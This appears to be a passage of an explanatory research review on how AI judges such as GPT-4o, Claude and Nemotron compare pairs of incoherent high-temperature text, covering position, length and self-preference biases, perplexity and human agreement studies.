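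The ratings also show only indirectly how the judge handles pairs of broken texts. Of the 16 published opponents that Mirror could face, 13 were trained models or real text, so its rating depends mainly on how often it lost to fluent or partly fluent text. Two incoherent generators can end up with very different ratings even if the judge always calls their direct matches a tie. The paper does not report the results of these direct matches, but Franca and Tong say they released the step-by-step rating records with their code, and those records might show how the judge decided them.

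There is also no human ranking to check the judges against. Nine people compared texts from the 12 trained models and real text, but Franca and Tong left out the four incoherent generators because their incoherence was obvious. That made sense because they wanted to tell trained models apart, but it means nobody knows whether people would agree on an order for Mirror, Top-k IID and Periodic.

The human study gives limited support to one judge, Nemotron, on the trained models. After removing four flagged entries, Franca and Tong had 300 comparisons, or about four for each possible pairing. Nemotron's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, and MiniMax-M3's had almost none. But the people read only the first 35 words of each text, while the judges read all 1,024 tokens. The people also rated two of the trained models above real text. Nemotron's agreement with people on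 the trained models is not evidence of how well it chooses between two word lists.

Finally, the judges had no prompt. In a typical comparison of samplers, both texts answer the same request, and a judge might prefer a broken answer that still contains a few words on the topic. The tournament can't show how much a prompt would help the judges.

### GPT-4o and Claude

No published study appears to have tested how GPT-4o or Claude chooses between two collapsed high-temperature outputs. Claims about how either model judges such pairs are therefore inferences from other judges or other kinds of text.

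The usual designs don't show a judge two broken texts together. When Parupudi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank answers, each badly broken answer appeared beside two fluent ones. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026), which proposes another truncation sampler, used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to compare every sampler with the same model's greedy output, the text produced by always taking the most likely token. At temperature 3, top-p won 0% of 500 comparisons with one model and 0.4% with another. Top-p and eta-sampling both collapsed in that test, but the judge never saw their outputs together. The paper's human evaluation covered only two samplers, both of which stayed coherent.

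The nearest test of GPT-4o is the story scoring in *Top-H Decoding*. GPT-4o read stories from three samplers side by side, and its scores for top-p's often fragmented text at temperature 2 depended heavily on the criterion. These are the averages, out of 10, for stories by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Top-p stories | Creativity | Narrative flow |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Temperature 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

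The loss of coherence hardly affected the creativity score. On two of the three prompts, GPT-4o rated top-p's stories at temperature 2 as more creative than min-p's, although min-p's scored much higher for narrative flow. Only one of the three samplers had become incoherent, so this comparison did not test pairs in which both texts were broken. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o's choice between two broken texts could change if the instructions emphasised creativity instead of coherence.

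### Finding poor texts one at a time

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Claude notice poor writing that is not total gibberish. They used machine-written summaries of news articles from SummEval, an existing dataset. Three people who had built summarization systems had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Li and colleagues treated these ratings as correct and called a summary unacceptable on any criterion where it scored 3 or lower.

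They then asked nine language models to rate the same summaries, one at a time. Each model received the article, the summary and the definition of one criterion, and had to write an analysis before giving its rating. The dataset also included ratings from crowdworkers.

Accuracy would be misleading here because most summaries were acceptable. A judge that approved everything would be right about fluency 93% of the time. Li and colleagues instead used precision, the share of flagged summaries that were unacceptable, and recall, the share of unacceptable summaries that the judge flagged.

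| Criterion | Summaries unacceptable to developers | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Crowdworker precision | Crowdworker recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 65% | 71% | 8% | 17% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% | 9% | 30% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 44% | 69% | 24% | 17% |

In a batch of 1,000 summaries like these, about 409 would be unacceptably incoherent. GPT-4 would flag about 248, about 196 of them correctly, so it would miss more than half of the incoherent ones. The crowdworkers did worse on every criterion.

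For Claude, the main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each score in the table below is the mean of two F1 scores, one for acceptable summaries and one for unacceptable ones. The judges do better on acceptable summaries, so the mean is higher than the F1 for unacceptable summaries alone. For coherence, GPT-4's F1 is 0.80 on acceptable summaries and 0.60 on unacceptable ones, which gives the 0.70 in the table.

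| Rater | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Combining the three models into a panel helped only a little. On summaries with unacceptable fluency, the panel's F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the best single model.

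When Li and colleagues read the explanations behind the mistakes, they found that judges often strayed from the criterion. GPT-4 lowered summaries' coherence scores because of capitalization, and it scored short ones harshly. Claude was lenient about grammar. The reference ratings were also imperfect, since the developers sometimes accepted summaries with spelling mistakes that the models had correctly flagged.

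These flaws are much milder than those in collapsed text, and the judges graded single summaries rather than choosing between two. A judge that misses half of the mildly incoherent summaries could still recognise word salad almost every time, as GPT-4o did for Parupudi and colleagues. The study is most relevant to pairs of texts near the point of breakdown, where both are partly readable but one is more incoherent. It also suggests that crowdworkers' votes would be a poor standard for such pairs.

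### Whether a right answer exists

If a judge's choice between two broken texts looks arbitrary, the judge may not be at fault. The texts may be equally bad, or both may be so bad that the judge should reject them. But one may also be better in a way the judge misses. These possibilities affect the win rate differently, and existing evidence can only partly distinguish them.

Two outputs from Top-k IID would be the clearest case of two texts with no real difference. They contain different words in a different order, but both are random draws from the same 64 tokens, and there is hardly any sense in which one is better written. Mirror and Top-k IID are harder to call equal. Franca and Tong also used six automatic measures of how closely each generator's output as a whole resembles real text, and Mirror scored better than Top-k IID on all six, so their outputs differ measurably. The two-against-two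 split among the judges doesn't show whether a reader would call that a difference in quality.

People can disagree even about readable text. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective qualities, and that researchers create an illusion of one by taking the median of conflicting ratings. In one of their datasets, six people rated how well programmers' notes described changes to code, on a scale from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the notes, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. In another, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of this material was broken, so these results can't show how people would rate broken text. But such disagreement does mean that a majority vote on a broken pair would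 be a weak standard unless the voters mostly agreed with one another.

A judge can also miss a difference that exists. Phrase bank is the most likely example in the tournament, because its text is partly real English and three judges ranked it above the other incoherent generators. MiniMax-M3 ranked it last, though the differences in its ratings were small enough to be noise. Real samplers may also differ in this way. If the accuracy gap that Tan and colleagues found between epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling extends to the stories those samplers produce, a judge comparing the stories directly would have a real difference to detect.

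*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) shows how this failure can look in fluent text. Judges compared pairs of passages in both orders, with one passage in each pair more relevant to a search query. They rarely preferred the less relevant passage both times, but about 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model, ended in a tie. In about three quarters of these ties, the judge chose different passages in the two orders and reported more than 95% confidence both times, so its confidence scores did not reveal that the verdicts were unreliable.

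"Both bad" can be the right answer even when one text is slightly better, because it means that neither text is acceptable, while a preference only ranks one above the other. For a researcher who wants to know whether two samplers are usable at temperature 2, "both bad" is more useful than a preference. MiniMax-M3's 93% tie rate shows that some judges readily give this answer, but MiniMax-M3 gave it so often for trained models' text that the answer is little help in telling how broken a text was.

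GPT-4o can also reject both answers when both are poor. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested it with one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", under several sets of judging instructions, and found that it mostly rejected both because they were too short to be helpful. But one-word answers are coherent, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o would treat two pages of word salad the same way.

Offering a third answer doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, compared two continuations of the same web page. It could pick A or B as the winner, or answer C to pick neither. It chose C in 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of the matches still ended in a tie because Phi-4 named different winners when the order of the texts changed. MiniMax-M3's ties came mostly from rejecting both texts. A win rate that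 counts every tie as half a win doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

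## Why judges have little to go on in unfamiliar text

An AI judge's training probably included few comparisons between incoherent texts. Models learn human preferences mostly from fluent answers, and the usual judging criteria only work on text that has a meaning. Without those criteria, a judge may rely on weaker cues, such as how predictable a text is or how well it opens. Researchers have tested how well a model trained on human preferences ranks incoherent texts, but only with one small model. The rest of this explanation relies on studies of fluent text or on conjecture.

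### Training on fluent answers

Developers commonly teach a model what people prefer by showing it pairs of answers with human verdicts. Often they first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores predicts the verdict:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Developers can then use the reward model to train a chatbot, which may later serve as a judge. A pair is useful for this only if people mostly agree on which answer is better, so developers remove the rest.

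*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes this filtering for a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs. The answers came from 17 popular models, so broken text was probably rare. Three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale, and could also mark that neither answer was valid. The researchers dropped any pair that even one person marked this way, as well as pairs with large disagreements, and they left ties out when training reward models. This is sensible for teaching helpfulness, but the resulting models are never trained on a pair where the right verdict is "neither". The full preference data behind GPT-4o and Claude is not public, so we can only infer that their training has a similar gap.

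When broken text gets into such data, its label may be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a case in which the reference scores were 2 for a correct "no" and 4 for a jumble of unrelated questions, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in summaries that people had already ranked. They then checked whether a small reward model still preferred the summary that people had chosen. It did so 72.3% of the time on intact summaries, and its accuracy fell as the damage increased. The model stayed confident under moderate damage despite making more mistakes, but under heavy damage its confidence dropped to match its accuracy.

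LeVine and colleagues found that translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy to 65.7%, similar to the effect of corrupting words with a probability of about 15%. They caution that the original human ranking may no longer hold for heavily corrupted summaries, so some of the drop may occur because the texts no longer differ in quality. In either case the model had less basis for choosing between them, and a forced choice would hide its low confidence.

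Smaller changes in the text have smaller effects. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models to judge solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The solutions came from weaker models, which solved roughly a quarter of the problems, and stronger models, which solved nearly half.

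Judges trained on the weaker models' solutions scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models'. But these judges also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower before training, so the stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. A fairer comparison tests all the judges on the stronger models' solutions, where those trained on similar solutions beat those trained on the weaker models' solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

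High-temperature text is worse than the text the judge was trained on. Singh and colleagues found that a shift towards worse text mattered less than a shift towards better text. On weaker models' solutions, judges trained on stronger models' solutions scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weaker models' solutions. But all of these solutions were coherent and every pair had a right answer, so a judge that copes with weaker mathematics may still fail on incoherent text.

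### Criteria that need a meaning

Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and two collapsed samplers each produce a 12-word answer. Answer A is "Leaves chlorophyll because ladder the Tuesday amber, sinking its invoice under green." Answer B is "Velvet photon orbits a seven, kettle nor breathe autumn through stapled marmalade."

The standard instructions from Zheng and colleagues list six criteria. None of them gives a judge a good reason to prefer either answer, but most leave it some surface feature to latch on to:

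| Criterion | Applied to A and B | Surface feature that could sway a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Neither explains why leaves change colour | None that is obvious |
| Relevance | Neither addresses the question | A has more words about leaves and colour |
| Accuracy | Neither makes a claim that could be true or false | "Chlorophyll" belongs in a correct answer |
| Depth | Neither has an explanation to develop | "Because" in A resembles reasoning |
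| Creativity | Neither has an idea that could be original | "Stapled marmalade" in B is unusual |
| Level of detail | Neither has an account to fill in | "Tuesday" and "seven" look specific |

A judge that counts topical words would choose A, and one that rewards strange imagery would choose B. The instructions don't say how to weigh relevance against creativity, so either verdict is easy to justify.

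Adding coherence as a criterion doesn't show which answer is better, because both have a stretch that is almost grammatical ("sinking its invoice under green" in A, "Velvet photon orbits a seven" in B). Rating each answer separately doesn't distinguish them either. In the guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, the lowest of five correctness ratings covers answers that are completely incorrect or irrelevant, so A and B would both get a 1.

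The same guidelines include a checklist that would work better on incoherent text. It covers whether an answer repeats itself, changes style or uses the wrong language, all of which a reader can check even when the text is meaningless. If only one of two answers mixed scripts, a reader could use the checklist to tell them apart, but not to decide whether mixed scripts are worse than repetition.

This argument is a thought experiment that nobody has tested on pairs of word salad. The closest measurement comes from *Top-H Decoding*, in which GPT-4o scored stories and incoherence barely affected the creativity scores. We would expect this if strange wording can pass for originality.

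### A preference for predictable text

Judges may also favour text that they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why judges favour their own answers. They tested eight judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of the open model Vicuna, on 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues with human votes. Each judge saw the answers in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest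 of any judge.

Some of that gap would appear even without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the votes against it were probably close calls or mistakes, and a good judge would often disagree with those votes.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they tested their explanation on the other six judges and on several Llama models. They grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges and all the Llama models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and that a judge's own text is the most familiar to it.

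Later studies suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, still favoured some languages when the perplexities were equal.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output among the most predictable quarter of answers, clearly on coding tasks and very slightly on health questions.
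- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that changing the stated author of a text changes its score. Perplexity can't explain that, because the text is identical.

These results suggest that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference, though predictability may still be one of several things that influence a judge.

All of this research used readable answers, so extending it to incoherent text is conjecture. The two main kinds of degenerate text lie at opposite ends of the perplexity scale. Suppose a 200-token text repeats one 10-token phrase. If the judge gives each of the first 10 tokens a probability of 1 in 20, and every later token 95%, the perplexity is about 1.2. A word salad whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000. Real web text lies in between, at about 17 in Franca and Tong's measurements.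 A judge that ranked texts by predictability alone would therefore put the repeated phrase first, ordinary prose second and the word salad last.

Judges evidently don't do this when one of the texts is fluent. Most judges in Franca and Tong's tournament put the predictable, repeating word list below every trained model. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) also found that an automated scoring system gave lower scores when the researchers duplicated a response's text.

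A weak preference for predictable text could matter more when neither text is fluent. If one sampler falls into a loop at high temperature while another produces word salad, a judge with this preference would favour the loop, although both outputs are useless. The win rate would then reflect the type of failure instead of the quality of the text. The four judges in the tournament ordered the incoherent generators differently, so there is no sign yet that judges share such a preference.

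Predictability might be a better guide when both texts are word salad. The text with lower perplexity may contain fewer stray tokens, and a judge that favoured it would be detecting a real difference.

### Strong openings

High-temperature text can also start well and collapse later. Parupudi and colleagues based their concern that judges rate such text too generously on *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). The experiments in that paper show a broader problem, as they compare judges with experts on whole stories and don't isolate the effect of a strong opening.

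Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. Three creative-writing experts read each story and answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether its parts formed a unified whole and whether the ending felt earned. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 then answered the same questions. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts' majority verdict, where 0 is chance:

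| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Ending | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Agreement among the experts averaged 0.41, so the questions were difficult but not meaningless. Judges that can't tell a good ending from a bad one might well be relying on the opening, but they might also be wrong for other reasons. The stories were fluent, and these judges are now several generations old.

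*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) suggests how training could produce a bias towards openings. Reward models trained on only the first 40% to 50% of each answer's tokens did at least as well as models trained on full answers. If the start of an answer usually predicts which one people will prefer, training does little to make a model consider the rest. This result, too, comes from ordinary preference data.

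Recent judges do notice some bad endings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared five judges' scores for answers from a test of an AI dental hygiene coach, 35 of which had been cut short and 365 of which had not. All five judges scored the cut-off answers lower for following instructions, by between 0.17 (Granite-4.2-30B) and 0.68 (Claude Sonnet 5.5). But GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off answers slightly more complete (0.807 against 0.781). The two groups contained different answers, so that small difference may be chance. An answer that stops early is also easier to read than one that turns into gibberish.

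Favouring the better opening isn't always a mistake, but one opening can be better by chance. Suppose a sampler has a 2% chance of drawing a stray token at each step, and the text collapses at the first one. The fluent openings will average about 50 tokens, but in two thirds of pairs, one will be at least twice as long as the other. A judge that prefers longer openings would often have a clear favourite, even though both texts came from the same sampler.

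Over many prompts those differences would cancel out. If a second sampler had a 3% chance of a stray token, the first would have the longer opening in about 60% of pairs, and the win rate would reflect a real difference in how long their text stays readable. But texts at very high temperatures may become incoherent within a few words, leaving almost no opening to compare.

### What judges can still notice

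The case against judges can be overstated, because large models were probably trained on plenty of spam, scanning errors and garbled web pages, and they can often describe what is wrong with broken text.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) traced how two open-weight judges, Themis and Prometheus, processed summaries that had been damaged in eight ways. Early layers registered each damaged word, whichever criterion the judge was applying. A judge could probably use that information to rank two lightly damaged texts by their number of faults. It is less clear that the information would help when almost every word in both texts is out of place.

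Models can also rate nonsense on a scale. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B to rate 200 strange sentences from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (makes sense). Both models gave lower ratings than people did. The people agreed only weakly with each other (rank correlation 0.16), so even human ratings would be an unreliable standard for ordering such sentences.

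The models were also good at inventing situations in which the sentences would make sense. People gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating, but raised it to 6 after reading either model's explanation. On average, the invented contexts raised ratings from about 3.9 to 5.3 or 5.4. These were single, mostly grammatical sentences, which are very different from pages of word salad. Still, a judge with this skill might find a plausible reason to prefer either of two incoherent texts, and its explanation would then be poor evidence that one was better.

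## What decides the verdict when quality does not

A judge that is forced to choose between two texts must pick a winner even when it finds no difference in quality. Studies of judges suggest that the choice is also influenced by which text comes first, which text is longer, and chance. Nearly all of these studies used fluent text, so applying their results to pairs of incoherent texts is an inference.

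### A simple model of a verdict

A small model shows how these influences combine. Suppose a judge compares texts A and B, and the probability that it chooses A is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}\big(\underbrace{w\,\Delta q}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{s\,b}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{c\,\Delta \ell}_{\text{length}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is how much better A seems to the judge, and $w$ is the weight the judge gives to quality. The position effect is $b$, and $s$ is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The difference in length is $\Delta \ell$, and its weight is $c$. The formula gives a probability, so the same pair can get different verdicts on different runs.

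The table covers the case where the position effect is 0.8 and the texts are equally long. The values in the last column hold if the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent.

| Quality term | A wins when first | A wins when second | Winner changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 12% |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 46% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 57% |

A quality term of 5 is like comparing a fluent answer with word salad, where the order of the texts hardly matters. When the quality term is zero, only the position term is left, and the first text wins 69% of the time because logistic(0.8) is 0.69. The position term is 0.8 in every row, and it decides more verdicts in the lower rows only because the quality term is smaller there.

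Quality doesn't affect the verdict when the two texts are equally bad or when the judge misses a real difference between them, and the verdicts look the same in both cases.

This model is an illustration and has not been fitted to data. No published study appears to have estimated its terms on pairs of incoherent texts. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model that also has a length term for each judge, but it covers pairwise verdicts on ordinary outputs.

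### Position

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured position bias on texts that were hard to tell apart. Four models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, revising their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. Four judges then compared the summaries of each article in pairs, for a total of 1,200 pairs per judge. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name a winner. The researchers ran the test twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after.

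The winner changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Coin tosses would give 50%, but they would favour each slot equally often. These judges mostly favoured one slot:

| Judge | Article placed | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Implied position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | +1.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | −0.63 |
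| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | +0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | −0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | +0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | −0.04 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the choice model, not a figure from the paper. If $x$ is the combined quality and length term, the odds that the first slot wins are $e^{b+x}$ in one order and $e^{b-x}$ in the other. Multiplying them cancels $x$:

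$$\frac{P(\text{first slot wins both})}{P(\text{second slot wins both})} = e^{b+x}\,e^{b-x} = e^{2b}$$

The position term is therefore half the natural logarithm of that ratio. This assumes that the two verdicts vary independently and that a judge's position term is the same for every pair, neither of which is likely to be exactly true. Still, the results suggest that 0.8 is a realistic size. GPT-5-mini's term is −0.78 when the article comes last, so the model would choose the second of two equal summaries about 69% of the time.

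The direction of the position bias depended on the prompt layout. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from strongly favouring the first summary to favouring the second when the layout changed. A position term measured with one layout may therefore not apply to another, even for the same judge.

Zarei and colleagues also found that the pairs on which judges changed their verdicts were about as similar in meaning as the other pairs, averaging 0.876 and 0.868 respectively on a measure with a maximum of 1. They suggest that judges rely on position whenever quality gives them little basis for choosing. The similarity result is compatible with that explanation but doesn't test it well, because nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, and two similar summaries can still differ in quality.

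Dissimilar texts can also be equal in quality, and this case matters more for incoherent pairs, since two pieces of word salad may share almost no words and be equally useless. When the judges could answer "Equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders were somewhat more similar than the pairs where they named a winner in both orders (0.893 against 0.865). A judge that takes similarity as a sign of equal quality might be less likely to call two dissimilar pieces of word salad equal.

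### What an "Equal" option changes

Letting the judges answer "Equal" did not by itself make them more consistent. In six of the eight settings, the two orders gave different results on a larger share of pairs than before. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. It reversed its choice on only 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it named a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other.

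DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option to call two summaries equal. With the article first, it called only one of 1,200 pairs equal in either order, yet its inconsistency rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new instructions had changed which summary it chose, and the share of times it chose the first one rose from 75.6% to 84.5%.

The "Equal" option worked better when the judges first wrote an assessment of each summary and then compared the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. Together, the written assessments and the "Equal" option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging the same four criteria without either. Most of the agreement between the two orders was on ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%.

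That may be a fair result for summaries of similar quality, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts. Their figures measure how consistent a judge's verdicts are with each other, so a judge that always answered "Equal" would look perfectly consistent.

### Closer answers, less consistent verdicts

An earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the order of two answers affects the verdict more when they are close in quality. It tested 15 judges on general questions and software tasks. On the general questions, where the judges had to name a winner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time and GPT-4o 76%.

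Part of that relationship comes from how they measured the quality gap. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted every inconsistent verdict as half a win. If all the verdicts on a model changed with the order of the texts, its win rate would be exactly 50% and its gap zero, however good or bad it was. The gap can be at most half the share of consistent verdicts, so a gap of 40 points requires at least 80% consistency. A small gap, however, doesn't require low consistency.

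SAGE, the test introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoids this problem by controlling where the answers come from. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Judges compared every pair in both orders, with ties allowed, and these were the shares of pairs on which their two verdicts did not match:

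| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People (sample of 50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Stronger judges were generally more consistent, but all 13 judges tested got worse on the hard version. According to the abstract, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This matches the table for Gemini-2.5-Pro but not for GPT-5-Chat. The human figures include disagreement between people, because different annotators judged the two orders.

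A separate reward model confirmed that answers in the hard version were closer in quality. SAGE is therefore better evidence than the win-rate gaps for the claim that judges become unreliable as the quality difference shrinks. Like the answers in the hard version, two incoherent texts from one sampler come from the same source, but the answers in SAGE were all readable.

Judges can be even less consistent on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts in 78.7% of cases on one dataset when the two texts were swapped. Guessing evenly among "first", "second" and "tie" would be inconsistent less often, so the order of the texts must have strongly influenced its choices.

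One experiment in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) did include incoherent text, but only one text in each pair was incoherent. Judges chose between a story and a shuffled copy of it. Asked which was more creative, the OLMo-2 and Zephyr base models, which had no assistant training, chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. But all three trained versions of OLMo-2 mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so they chose the intact story only about half the time.

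The wording of the question caused the failure. When asked which story was better, the versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr trained on example answers chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. In the choice model, the quality difference $\Delta q$ was large for both questions, but its weight $w$ was close to zero when the question was about creativity. The question can lead a judge to ignore even an obvious difference in quality, and the difference is much smaller when both texts are incoherent.

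### Length

Judges often favour longer answers. When Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer one's share of wins, among comparisons with a winner, fell from about 74% to about 57%. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. A longer summary can include more of the article, so some of the original preference may have been justified.

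Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, separated the two more directly by comparing judges with people. Their dataset has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human verdicts on overall quality and four specific criteria. The 12 AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, averaged over the criteria and languages, while people chose it 60.2% of the time. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, Claude Sonnet 4 6.6 points more often and Gemini-2.5-Pro 2.8 points more often. On the English pairs, however, GPT-5 chose the longer answer less often than people did.

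The judges' extra preference for longer answers was larger when the gap in length was larger. On overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies with length, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

Pairs that human annotators called ties come closest to having a quality term of zero. When a judge named a winner on these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. In the choice model, that rate corresponds to a length term of about 0.79, close to the position term in the example. This may overstate the effect of length, because only one annotator judged each pair and may have missed a real difference in quality.

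High-temperature samples often run to the maximum number of tokens. If both texts in a broken pair reach the limit, their token counts match, so the length term will usually be small. If only one does, the difference in length can be very large, as it was between top-p's and mirostat's science answers in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

No published study appears to have measured length preference in pairs of incoherent texts, so it isn't clear whether a difference in length would favour the longer or the shorter one. A judge that associates length with information might still prefer the longer text, but it could also treat each extra page of gibberish as another fault.

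Length-controlled win rates don't solve this problem. Dubois and colleagues validated their correction on fluent answers, and its regression can separate length from quality only if the length gap varies between pairs. Suppose sampler A always runs to the length limit, sampler B always stops early, and the gap is nearly the same in every pair. The regression's length feature is then close to 1 for every pair, so the regression can estimate only the sum of the model term and the length term.

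If A wins 69% of these comparisons, the model and length terms sum to about 0.8. The regression could attribute all of that to the model, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 69%, or all of it to length, which gives 50%. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well. A penalty on large length terms would push the result towards 69%, but because of the penalty rather than the data. If both samplers always run to the limit, there is no length difference to correct for, and the other problems remain.

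### Chance

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair in repeated runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict. This flip rate is a different measure from the order changes above.

Flip rates varied widely around the average. Half of the tasks had rates of about 5% or less, but just over a quarter had rates above 20%, and one reached 56% with GPT-4.1-mini. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

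The judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Both answers in each pair were good, averaging above 9, and their averages typically differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the judges often picked a winner. Two incoherent texts would probably both score near the bottom, so a judge would have just as little reason to prefer either one.

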